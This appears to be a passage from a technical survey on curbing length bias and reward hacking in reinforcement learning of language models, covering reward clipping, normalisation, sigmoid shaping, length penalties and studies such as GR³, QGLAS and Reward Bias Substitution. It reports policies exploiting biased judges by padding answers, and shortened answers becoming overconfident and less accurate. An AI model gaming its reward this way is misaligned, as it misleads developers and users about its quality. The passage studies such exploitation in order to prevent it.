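Training software can clip the reward, the predictions of a value model, or the probability ratios in the policy update.

Reward clipping replaces any score outside a fixed range with the nearest limit:

$$r' = \mathrm{clip}(r, -c, c)$$

If rewards are clipped at $c = 2$, a padded essay that a scalar reward model scores at 6 counts as 2, so the policy gains no extra reward by raising the score above 2.

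Value clipping usually refers to PPO's value model, which predicts the reward to expect from a partly written answer. An answer's advantage depends on how far its reward exceeds the prediction. Some implementations limit how far the prediction can move while PPO learns from one batch. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the clipped loss:

$$V_t^{\text{clip}} = \mathrm{clip}\big(V_\phi(s_t),\ V_t^{\text{old}}-\varepsilon_v,\ V_t^{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_v\big)$$

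$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\max\big((V_\phi(s_t)-\hat R_t)^2,\ (V_t^{\text{clip}}-\hat R_t)^2\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the text so far, $V_\phi$ is the current prediction, $V_t^{\text{old}}$ is the prediction from when the policy generated the answer, and $\hat R_t$ is the target. Suppose the old prediction is 0.5, the limit $\varepsilon_v$ is 0.2 and the target is 1.0. If the new prediction reaches 0.8, the clipped value is 0.7, which has the larger error, so the loss uses it. Because the clipped value is constant, the prediction stops moving. If the prediction overshoots to 1.4, the unclipped error is larger, and the loss moves the prediction back toward the target.

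Value clipping steadies the value model but does not lower the reward for a padded answer. It could even slightly prolong exploitation, because a value model that adjusts slowly to rising rewards keeps the advantages of padded answers large for longer. Its general usefulness is also doubtful. According to a summary by Vitalab, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a large study of simulated control tasks, advises against it.

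The remaining operation limits importance weights, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Under GRPO's clip, a token can stop contributing to the update once its ratio passes the limit. MiniMax found that this dropped rare words such as "However" and "Wait" from the update, though they often mark a turn in the reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* therefore introduced CISPO, which caps a token's weight but keeps the token in the update.

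Limits on importance weights can affect length even when no judge is involved. In *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied algorithms that use one importance ratio for a whole answer. The logarithm of this ratio varies more in long answers, with a standard deviation of about $0.03\sqrt{L}$ in their data. With symmetric limits and an upper limit of 1.67, their formula implies that clipping affects about 9% of 100-token answers, 60% of 1,000-token answers and 87% of 10,000-token answers.

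When Mao and colleagues trained policies on mathematics with rule-based rewards, answers became extremely long under a fixed clipping limit, and much of the extra text was filler. They suggest that clipping had suppressed the penalties for long wrong answers. A limit that grew with $\sqrt{L}$ kept lengths moderate and raised the final average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter policy from 46.1% to 49.0%. Making the fixed limit much wider did not help. CISPO limits each token separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

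### What MiniMax may have clipped

None of these operations clearly matches MiniMax's description. M1's training used group-relative advantages and no value model, so it had no value predictions to clip. CISPO limits importance weights and doesn't act on the reward, whereas MiniMax wrote that its techniques made reward signals less sensitive to extreme values.

Reward clipping fits that purpose better, but it would have little effect on M1's comparisons with reference answers, which already score −1, 0 or 1. Clipping at $c = 1$ changes nothing, and clipping at $c = 0.5$ changes the scores to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, but dividing by the group's standard deviation then restores the original advantages.

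Another possibility is that MiniMax clipped the advantages, which can be extreme even when the rewards are not. If one of sixteen answers scores 1 and the others score 0, its advantage is 3.87. If that answer scored 1 only because of padding, clipping the advantage at 2 would roughly halve its effect on the policy. MiniMax mentions no such limit, so this is an inference.

### Centring and scaling

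Normalisation can combine two steps. Centring subtracts a baseline from each reward, and scaling divides the result by a measure of spread.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) tested centring with PPO and a scalar reward model by subtracting the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt. Reward improved similarly with and without this step, but training was steadier with it. Answers still grew by 75 tokens under the study's PPO recipe, which included centring. Subtracting a reference answer's reward has no effect under GRPO, because it shifts every reward in a group equally and the shifts cancel out.

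Scaling has a larger effect. Suppose a judge scores four equally good answers 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 in order of length:

| Length (tokens) | Score | Minus the group mean | Divided by the group's standard deviation | Divided by a batch-wide standard deviation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.70 | −0.015 | −1.34 | −0.05 |
| 400 | 0.71 | −0.005 | −0.45 | −0.02 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
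| 600 | 0.73 | 0.015 | 1.34 | 0.05 |

The group's standard deviation is only 0.011, so dividing by it multiplies the differences by about 89. Four essays of clearly different quality, scored 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, would receive the same advantages, so a trivial preference for length produces as strong an update as a large difference in quality.

One remedy is to subtract the group mean and leave out the division. The leave-one-out version of the REINFORCE algorithm does something similar by subtracting the average reward of the other answers. In the example, its advantages run from −0.02 to 0.02, so the group has little influence compared with groups whose scores differ more.

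Normalising over the batch lies between these options. The developer subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of all the centred rewards in the batch. The last column of the table shows the result. However, the strength of the update then depends on the other tasks in the batch. If a batch contains many mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1, their larger spread reduces the influence of the essays. Subtracting the batch mean instead of the group mean would cause another problem, because every answer to a prompt with generally high scores would receive a positive advantage.

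Small gaps can also reflect real differences. A judge that scores every essay between 0.70 and 0.75 may still rank them correctly, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would enlarge those gaps enough for training to use them. One compromise is to increase the small constant that many implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. None of these studies tested this. With a constant of 0.05, the longest answer in the table would have an advantage of 0.25, and the best of the four clearly different essays would have an advantage of 1.10.

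Whether scaling magnifies a slight preference also depends on which scores the GenRM can return. A GenRM that returns −1, 0 or 1 may score all four answers as ties, and then the group has no effect. If it mistakenly gives the longest answer a 1 and the others 0, that answer's advantage is 1.73 with scaling and 0.75 without, so scaling makes much less difference than in the example above.

Counting wins discards the size of each preference before normalisation begins. If a judge compares every pair and always slightly prefers the longer answer, the four answers have 0, 1, 2 and 3 wins. Scaling turns these into the same advantages as before, from −1.34 to 1.34. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the win counts are the same whether the judge's preferences are slight or strong.

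### A sigmoid of the centred reward

A smoother alternative to clipping reduces the gain from each further increase as the score rises. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that has limits, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares an answer's score with the scores of $M$ reference answers from the original policy:

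$$r' = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is preferred over that reference. If the two score the same, the term is 0.5. Raising the new answer's score by 1 point increases the term to 0.73. If the new answer already scores 4 points above the reference, another point only raises the term from 0.982 to 0.993, so padding the answer brings little extra reward.

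Fu and colleagues tested PAR with scalar reward models. One reference answer worked about as well as ten, but a sigmoid without centring performed much worse. They also found that the reward model's estimated probability of preference tracked an outside judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8, which supports reducing the incentive to pursue higher scores.

In one set of experiments, they trained four policies on conversations, with and without PAR. GPT-5-nano compared the results with the policies from before reinforcement learning. The table describes the resulting win rates:

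| Policy | PPO, original reward | PPO with PAR | GRPO, original reward | GRPO with PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Falls gradually after about 10,000 steps | Rises steadily | Stable | Stable |
| Gemma2-9B | Falls to zero | Stable | Declines slightly late in training | Declines slightly late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Collapses | Stays above 0.6 | Falls from 0.68 to 0.52 | Ends near 0.62 |
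| Qwen3-4B | Improves gradually | Improves gradually | Ends near 0.84 | Ends near 0.81 |

PAR prevented severe failures in PPO but made less difference in GRPO. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to steadier value estimates, and GRPO has no value model. All the PPO runs used the clipped value loss, so clipping alone did not prevent the failures.

Scaling may also undo part of PAR's effect in GRPO. If all the answers in a group score between 4 and 5 points above the reference, their shaped rewards lie between 0.982 and 0.993. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then widens this narrow range again, giving the rewards a standard deviation of 1. Fu and colleagues did not test this inference.

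The experiments provide little evidence about length. Some of the unshaped PPO policies became verbose. One, when asked to compare the cost of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, described beaches, snorkelling and hotels at length without comparing any prices. But for the runs in the table, Fu and colleagues measured only reward and win rate. They recorded average length in separate experiments with Gemma2-2B. All their recipes also penalised answers above a set length, so even those measurements do not isolate the effect of the sigmoid.

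The separate experiments compared several ways of transforming the reward, including clipping to within one standard deviation of the mean, standardising, and rescaling between the lowest and highest scores. PAR, rescaling and a reward model with averaged weights had the highest win rates after one pass through the data. PAR's win rate remained high during a second pass, while those of the other two fell. Fu and colleagues conclude that PAR delays reward hacking and gives developers more time to stop training, but has limited benefit for the quality of the best checkpoint.

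### Tests of reward clipping that measured length

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) directly examined how reward clipping affects length. They trained Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, using PPO and a scalar reward model, with reward limits of 2, 4 or none, while also varying other settings. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with the original model's, which averaged 220 tokens. The researchers then looked for the highest score at each average length, so that a policy could not appear better just by writing more.

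A suitable limit on rewards improved the scores of policies whose answers stayed close to the original length. It also helped with ReMax, an algorithm that has no value model, but a limit of 1 could hinder learning there by removing differences between the rewards for good answers. Chen and colleagues found no simple rule for choosing the limit. Reward clipping also made the KL penalty matter less and the best limit on probability ratios harder to identify.

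At every average response length from 210 tokens upwards, the ordinary reward model gave worse results than ODIN's reward model, which was trained to separate quality from length. This held even after a wider search that combined reward clipping with length penalties. Reward clipping can improve the balance between quality and length, but in this study it was less effective than changing the reward model.

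Singhal and colleagues found that several changes to PPO, including reward scaling, reduced the growth in length but also lowered the reward. They also trained with output length as the only reward and reproduced most of the improvement in simulated preferences that learned reward models had produced. If a study reports only a higher win rate after clipping, the policy may therefore be writing longer answers rather than exploiting its reward model less.

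### Why the longer answer stays ahead

Clipping, centring, scaling and the sigmoid never reverse the order of two scores, so a long answer that scores higher than a short one still scores at least as high afterwards. At best, clipping sets both scores to the same limit and creates a tie.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) examined the Chinese test pairs on which its scalar reward model disagreed most with human preferences. In these pairs, the reward model gave higher scores to notably longer answers that often contained invented facts. When the question was who the gymnast Zou Kai is, it scored a longer answer with a false birth date and birthplace much higher than a short, accurate one. A sigmoid would narrow the gap between the two scores, but the false answer would still score higher.

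Under GRPO, narrowing all the gaps may not even reduce the pressure towards longer answers. That pressure, $\Phi = \sum A_iL_i$, can also be written as

$$\Phi = N s_L\,\mathrm{corr}(r,L)$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, $s_L$ the standard deviation of their lengths, and the last term the correlation between reward and length within the group. The size of the score differences has disappeared from the formula. A transformation can change the pressure only by changing the correlation.

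The table shows the pressure on length in two groups of answers, each with lengths of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens. In the first group, the answers are equally good but the judge steadily prefers longer ones. In the second, the judge ranks the first three answers correctly but mistakenly gives the longest an extreme score. The pressure is shown after scaling by the group's standard deviation, and the sigmoid uses a reference score of 0.

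| Scores, from shortest to longest answer | Original reward | Clipped at 2 | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady preference: 0, 1, 2, 3 | 894 | 844 | 870 |
| One extreme score: 2, 1, 0, 6 | 483 | −121 | 64 |

Clipping and the sigmoid barely affect the steady preference, but they greatly reduce the influence of the extreme score. Clipping also reverses the overall pressure, although the longest answer still ties for the highest reward. Both methods therefore work better for occasional extreme mistakes than for the consistent preference for longer outputs that MiniMax described.

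Clipping the scores for parts of an answer before adding them can change how answers rank. If a judge gives every reasoning step a positive score, a policy can raise the total by adding steps. Capping each step's score at zero prevents this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) discusses limits on step rewards as a way to discourage repetition and unnecessary length. These limits don't apply to a GenRM that gives the whole answer a single score.

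### Combining these tools with other corrections

Reward clipping and bounded shaping can keep rare extreme scores from dominating training and may delay reward hacking, but on their own they don't remove a steady preference for length. That requires something that can change how responses are ranked, such as a length correction, a retrained judge or an explicit length term in the reward. Normalising rewards without dividing by the group's standard deviation can keep small preferences small, provided that the judge's scores still reflect their size.

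A developer should correct scores for length bias first, then clip them, and normalise last. Clipping before the correction can distort the gap between answers. Suppose a short answer scores 2.5 with no length bias, while a long answer scores 3.5, of which 1.5 comes from length bias. Correcting the scores gives 2.5 and 2.0, so the short answer leads by 0.5. Clipping both scores at 2 and then correcting them gives 2.0 and 0.5, which triples the lead to 1.5.

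Monitoring should use the judge's raw scores, from before clipping and normalisation. After group normalisation, the advantages have a mean of zero and, unless all the scores are equal, a standard deviation of one, so they cannot show whether the judge's scores are rising overall or whether the gaps between answers have become trivial. Logging each group's original mean and standard deviation shows both, and also how often training updates are based on score differences as small as 0.01.

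## Length penalties and their side effects

A developer can also leave the judge unchanged and penalise the policy for length. Unlike clipping or normalisation, a length penalty can change which of two answers gets the higher reward, so it can offset a consistent preference for long answers. But it may also discourage useful detail, or make answers shorter but worse in ways that measuring length wouldn't detect.

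### Additive, multiplicative and capped terms

An additive penalty subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ for every token in an answer of length $L$:

$$r' = r - \lambda L$$

A multiplicative term scales the reward instead. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use a factor that depends on the average length $\bar L$ of the answers in the group:

$$r' = r\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha L/\bar L}$$

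The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength. They call this method Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³.

A capped penalty ignores length until an answer nears a limit $L_{\max}$. In *DAPO*'s version, which MiniMax adopted, the penalty grows in a straight line over a buffer of $B$ tokens and then stays at −1:

$$p(L)=\begin{cases}0 & L\le L_{\max}-B\\[2pt] \dfrac{L_{\max}-B-L}{B} & L_{\max}-B<L\le L_{\max}\\[2pt] -1 & L>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

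A hard cap is stricter and gives no reward to any answer over the limit.

Suppose a judge scores three answers to a question on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows each answer's reward under an additive penalty of 0.0007 per token, GR³ with $\alpha = 0.33$, a ramp from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and a hard cap at 1,000 tokens.

| Answer | Judge's score | Additive | Multiplicative | Ramp | Hard cap |
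|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1,200 tokens | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Good, 600 tokens | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Poor, 150 tokens | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The additive penalty ranks the poor short answer above the good long one, and any penalty above about 0.00057 per token would do the same. A policy can shorten its answers more easily than it can improve them, so it can raise its reward fastest by becoming very brief. Li, Lou and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$, and each time length fell quickly while task reward deteriorated. With the multiplicative term, task reward kept improving.

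A multiplicative penalty helps because a poor answer gains little by being short. A mediocre short answer can still win, though. If the 150-token answer scored 0.65 before the penalty, it would earn 0.60 after it, more than the good long answer.

The method also requires rewards that are never negative. If a GenRM gives −1 to an answer that loses to the reference, the factor moves that reward closer to 0 as the answer gets longer. A losing answer of half the average length would get −0.86, and one of twice the average length would get −0.60. A developer would first have to rescale the verdicts so that none is negative, for example to 0, 0.5 and 1.

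The ramp doesn't penalize most answers, which protects useful detail but also lets padding grow until it reaches the buffer. A hard cap has a sharper version of the same problem. Suppose a policy writes research plans, and any plan over 800 words scores zero. The policy can pad a 500-word plan to 790 words without penalty, but a careful 810-word plan scores zero. The cap limits the damage from a biased judge, but the policy may still fill the space allowed, as happened in Plesner and colleagues' runs with a 5,000-token limit.

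A single cap also sets the same limit for easy and hard prompts. Li, Lou and colleagues tested one on mathematics, using a rule-based reward that gave no credit for correct solutions over about 4,000 tokens. On MATH500, average length fell from 5,788 tokens with ordinary GRPO to 1,438, while accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 86.5%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 32.5%. A cap therefore suits tasks with a natural length, especially if the prompt states the limit so that the policy can adjust its response to fit.

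### Rescaling rewards in chat training

GR³ replaces the fixed limit with the group's average length, so a hard prompt that draws long answers gets a longer allowance. To choose $\alpha$, Li, Lou and colleagues required that the length term not give a negative advantage to a hypothetical answer with the group's highest score and average length. In a short calibration phase at the start of training, they looked for the largest $\alpha$ that met this condition at least 99.9% of the time, and chose 0.33. With $\alpha = 1$, answers became much shorter but the policy improved little.

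The condition doesn't protect a top-scoring answer that is longer than average. If 15 of 16 answers share the highest score, the longer of those 15 may score below the group's mean after rescaling. The researchers dropped groups in which every answer had the highest score, since only length would separate them.

The formula implies a similar problem for any tie above zero. If every answer in a group scores 0.2, the rescaled rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by their standard deviation removes the common factor of 0.2, so length has as much influence as it would if every answer had scored 0.9.

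The chat experiments used a scalar reward model and two Qwen3 policies without reasoning traces. Language models judged the results on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, and on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Length (tokens) | AlpacaEval score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
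| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

With plain GRPO, the larger policy's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto doubled in length. With GR³, they grew by only seven tokens, and the score rose more. A judge's bias toward long answers cannot explain that larger gain. The extra length under plain GRPO was evidently unnecessary for the improvement, and on AlpacaEval the smaller policy's answers became longer and worse under plain GRPO.

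These experiments also applied Fu and colleagues' sigmoid to the reward, but this did not stop the doubling. That fits the earlier finding that order-preserving transformations do not remove a steady length preference.

Length did not stay flat during the GR³ run. It rose at first, while the policy was improving, and then fell.

### Nvidia's group-relative length control

The best-documented length control for a GenRM comes from Nvidia. In the final stage of training described in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The GenRM compared each response with the next one, and the last with the first, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair and placed each response once in each position. In each comparison, the GenRM scored both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and a response's base reward was the average of its two scores. When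 both responses in a comparison received the same score, the GenRM's ranking broke the tie.

Length grew rapidly under this reward, so Nvidia added two terms for each part of the response. For the reasoning traces, with lengths $\ell_i$, it first computed

$$w_i = 1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_i = w_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j$$

The shortest trace in the group has $w = 1$ and the longest has $w = 0$. Subtracting the mean makes the adjustments sum to zero. Nvidia did the same for the final answers and added both results to the base reward:

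$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

If four traces are 400, 800, 1,200 and 2,000 tokens long, their values of $w$ are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Centring these values and multiplying by 0.5 gives adjustments of about 0.22, 0.09, −0.03 and −0.28.

The other term is a bonus for responses that are both short and good. The response with the shortest trace receives another 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the 80th percentile of the group, and the response with the shortest final answer can earn a separate 0.5 on the same condition. In a group of 16, usually only the best three or four responses meet this threshold. If the shortest response falls below it, no response gets that bonus.

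The quality condition applies only to the bonuses, so a weak response with the shortest trace and answer still gains a full point relative to a strong response with the longest of both. That may not matter when their helpfulness scores are 2 and 4, but it reverses their order when the scores are 3.2 and 3.8. The adjustments also don't depend on the absolute size of length differences. If the shortest and longest traces in a group are 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, they receive the same adjustments as if they were 1,000 and 5,000.

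Nvidia reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without loss of accuracy. It does not say which outputs it measured, or separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the basic adjustment. Still, the result comes from a full-scale run with a GenRM, and such evidence is rare for length control.

### Longer reasoning when the judge sees only the answer

According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the growth in length differed from reward hacking because most of it was in the reasoning trace, while the GenRM judged only the final answer. Nvidia compares this growth to a policy learning to use more computation on mathematics when doing so earns more reward. It adds that chat prompts usually need little reasoning, and calls the thinking it wanted to remove redundant.

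Hiding the trace from the judge rules out a direct reward for trace length. But the trace still gets the same advantage as the final answer, so the policy can earn more reward by using a longer trace to plan an answer with more of the features the judge overrates. Training can also lengthen traces by accident, because good answers happen to follow longer traces or because of how the algorithm averages over tokens.

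A held-out judge could help distinguish these cases by comparing answers written after full traces with answers written after shorter ones. If both it and the training judge score the full-trace answers higher, the extra thinking was probably useful. If only the training judge does, the policy may be exploiting that judge through the trace. Nvidia reports no such comparison, so its evidence does not rule out every form of reward hacking.

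Cutting the trace can be harmful even when the judge cannot see it. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, adapted Nvidia's model to eight Indian languages at the company Gnani.AI. In an unreleased experiment they trained it against a GenRM with 26 billion parameters, again with reasoning hidden, and tried three length terms:

| Length term | Outcome |
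|---|---|
| Reward for the shortest trace | Reasoning fell to zero |
| Two-sided ramp | Reasoning fell by 60%, and the AIME score dropped by more than 25 points |
| One-sided penalty | Kept the judged quality, and became the adopted design |

The reward for the shortest trace depends on length relative to the rest of the group, so the policy can always gain by writing a shorter one, even as all the traces shrink. A two-sided ramp presumably penalises traces both shorter and longer than a target, which pushes the policy towards that length whatever the problem requires. A one-sided penalty stops applying once a trace is short enough.

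Raj and colleagues describe these designs in only a few sentences, without formulas or settings, so readers cannot tell from the comparison how strong each term was. The AIME result still shows that a term meant to remove needless thinking during chat training can harm performance in mathematics, and the chat judge's scores may not reveal the harm.

### Keeping length from reversing a quality judgement

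GR³ and Nvidia's control both alter rewards before GRPO computes advantages. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (September 2026), Weng, Bi and colleagues show that this can reverse the direction of an update. An answer that the judge rated above average may end up with a negative advantage, so training discourages it. This can happen even to an answer that receives no length adjustment, because bonuses for other answers raise the group's mean.

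Their alternative, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS), computes advantages $A_i$ from the judge's scores alone and then adds a bonus to some of them:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{ref}}-L_i}{L_{\text{ref}}},\,0,\,c\right) \text{ if } A_i>0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the average length of the answers with positive advantages. Among these answers, only those shorter than $L_{\text{ref}}$ receive a bonus, which stops growing once an answer is shorter by the fraction $c$. The bonus is never negative, so no advantage changes sign.

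The strength of the bonus depends on how clearly the judge separates the better answers:

$$\lambda_g = s_{\text{all}}\Big[\beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\Big(1-\frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\Big)\Big]$$

The spread $s_{\text{all}}$ is the difference between the highest score in the group and the lower quartile, and $s_+$ is the spread among answers with positive advantages. The method limits their ratio to 1. When the better answers have nearly equal scores, it gives brevity more weight. The main Qwen3 runs used $\beta_{\min} = 0.3$ and $\beta_{\max} = 0.6$.

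The table applies both methods to four answers with similar scores. It uses $\alpha = 0.33$ for GR³ and $c = 0.5$ for QGLAS, and leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as Weng and colleagues did.

| Length (tokens) | Score | Advantage from score alone | Advantage with GR³ | Advantage with QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.70 | −0.030 | 0.049 | −0.030 |
| 500 | 0.72 | −0.010 | 0.013 | −0.010 |
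| 700 | 0.74 | 0.010 | −0.018 | 0.015 |
| 900 | 0.76 | 0.030 | −0.044 | 0.030 |

GR³ reverses all four signs, while QGLAS only strengthens the update for the 700-token answer. Such reversals are common when scores are finely graded. Weng and colleagues applied GR³ to stored answers and found that it reversed the sign of 5.1% of advantages with a scalar reward model, 18.6% with a language model that graded against a rubric, and 11.5% with one that gave an overall score. When they reduced the same scores to pass or fail, the rates fell below 1%. The stored answers came from different runs, which may explain some of the differences between the three judges.

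The researchers then trained two policies with a scalar reward model and adjusted each method to shorten outputs by about 30%. Each score below is the average across three benchmarks, and the lengths include reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Length (tokens) | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| No length control | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
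| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| Nvidia's control | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept nearly all of the improvement, while the other methods lost about a quarter to a third of it. Preventing reversals explains part of this difference. When Weng and colleagues set every reversed advantage in GR³ to zero, the method kept about 87% of the improvement, up from about 76%. Adapting the strength also mattered, since QGLAS with a fixed strength kept only 82%.

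They repeated the test with language models as judges, using either a rubric or an overall score. QGLAS made outputs 28% and 29% shorter and kept 99.4% of the improvement in both cases.

These runs are a fairly weak test of length exploitation because outputs grew by only about 10% without length control. The 30% reduction took them well below their original length, so the experiment mainly shows that QGLAS can trim verbosity that was mostly present before reinforcement learning.

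More importantly, QGLAS depends on the judge's ranking being right. If the four answers in the table were equally good and their scores rose only because of length, GR³ would correct the bias, but QGLAS would still reinforce the 900-token answer most. A reversed sign is useful when a small gap in scores comes from length bias, but harmful when the gap reflects merit. QGLAS therefore suits a judge whose ranking the developer has reason to trust, perhaps after recalibration, while a stronger length term may be a better temporary defence against a judge with a known length bias.

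A higher average score can also hide a decline in a particular skill. Training GLM-4.7-Flash without length control raised its average score by 17 points, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 53.0 to 40.1. With QGLAS, the model kept 98% of the average gain, but its instruction-following score was 39.0.

### Shorter answers that became overconfident

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) argues that removing one bias from a reward can push the policy towards another. Length, confidence and flattery often occur together in a policy's answers, and a reward model may respond to all of them. If the reward starts to favour short answers, other traits that are common in short answers can increase too.

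They tested this with an additive penalty. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model scored its answers to general requests. Training ran for 600 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty and the reward

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\frac{L}{100}$$

for $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8. The researchers trained four policies at each setting, starting from different random seeds.

| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
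|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy answers in its own words. Accuracy did not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have seen shorter answers and no apparent harm.

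Without the penalty, reinforcement learning did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy. This comparison, repeated over four seeds, is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favour the more confident text that remains.

The experiment does not isolate that mechanism. A shorter answer also leaves less room to recall relevant facts before giving a name or date, which could lower accuracy without any reward for confidence. The penalty was also crude, applying equally to good and bad answers, however short they were. GR³, Nvidia's control and QGLAS might avoid the problem, but their published evaluations do not include confidence.

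The study classifies the result of a correction by whether the trained policy's true quality improves and whether some irrelevant feature other than the target changes.

| Change in true quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| Unchanged | No useful effect | Substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

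In the GRPO experiment, factual accuracy fell and confidence rose, so the result counts as harmful substitution.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward biases. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, including two in the researchers' own re-evaluation. Another twelve found that the trained or selected answers improved, but did not track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence on the resulting policy's outputs.

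One of the re-evaluated methods was Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points when one of the calibrated reward models selected from many answers. Recalibrating a judge's scores therefore carries the same risk, even though the developer adds no explicit penalty to the reward.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish between success, improvement with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

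A small example adapted from their proof shows why. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, but only accuracy matters. If the three features are unrelated in the test set, removing length from the score stops the judge from rewarding length there and makes its scores agree better with accuracy.

Now four developers use this judge to train four different policies. The policies differ in which features tend to occur together in their answers. With a KL coefficient of 1, removing the reward for length makes the trained policy's answers one standard deviation shorter than they would have been. A feature correlated with length changes in proportion:

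| Policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Shortening long answers helps policy A, where they tend to be inaccurate, but hurts policy D, where they tend to be accurate. Policy C's short answers tend to be both confident and wrong. The test set, the old and new judges, and all the judges' scores are identical in all four cases. A larger test set of the same kind would not help, because it would still lack information about how each policy writes.

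The theorem proves only that such cases exist; they may not be typical. It also assumes that the test answers differ from those the policy writes before training. A developer who tests the judge on that policy's own samples and knows the KL coefficient can estimate the outcome of training by giving more weight to the samples that training would favour. But the estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers that the starting policy almost never writes, as happens when length grows by several standard deviations.

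A companion theorem shows that comparing the policy trained with the old reward to the policy trained with the corrected one is enough to tell the outcomes apart, if the developer measures true quality and every irrelevant feature that might change. The mathematics applies to any numerical reward, including a GenRM's score, but the training experiment used only a scalar reward model.

### Checking the trained policy's own answers

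After any length fix, whether a penalty, a score correction, new judging instructions or a retrained GenRM, the developer therefore needs to examine what the policy writes under the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend either a short training run or selecting the best of many samples with the corrected reward model, and testing at least two starting policies. They advise tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

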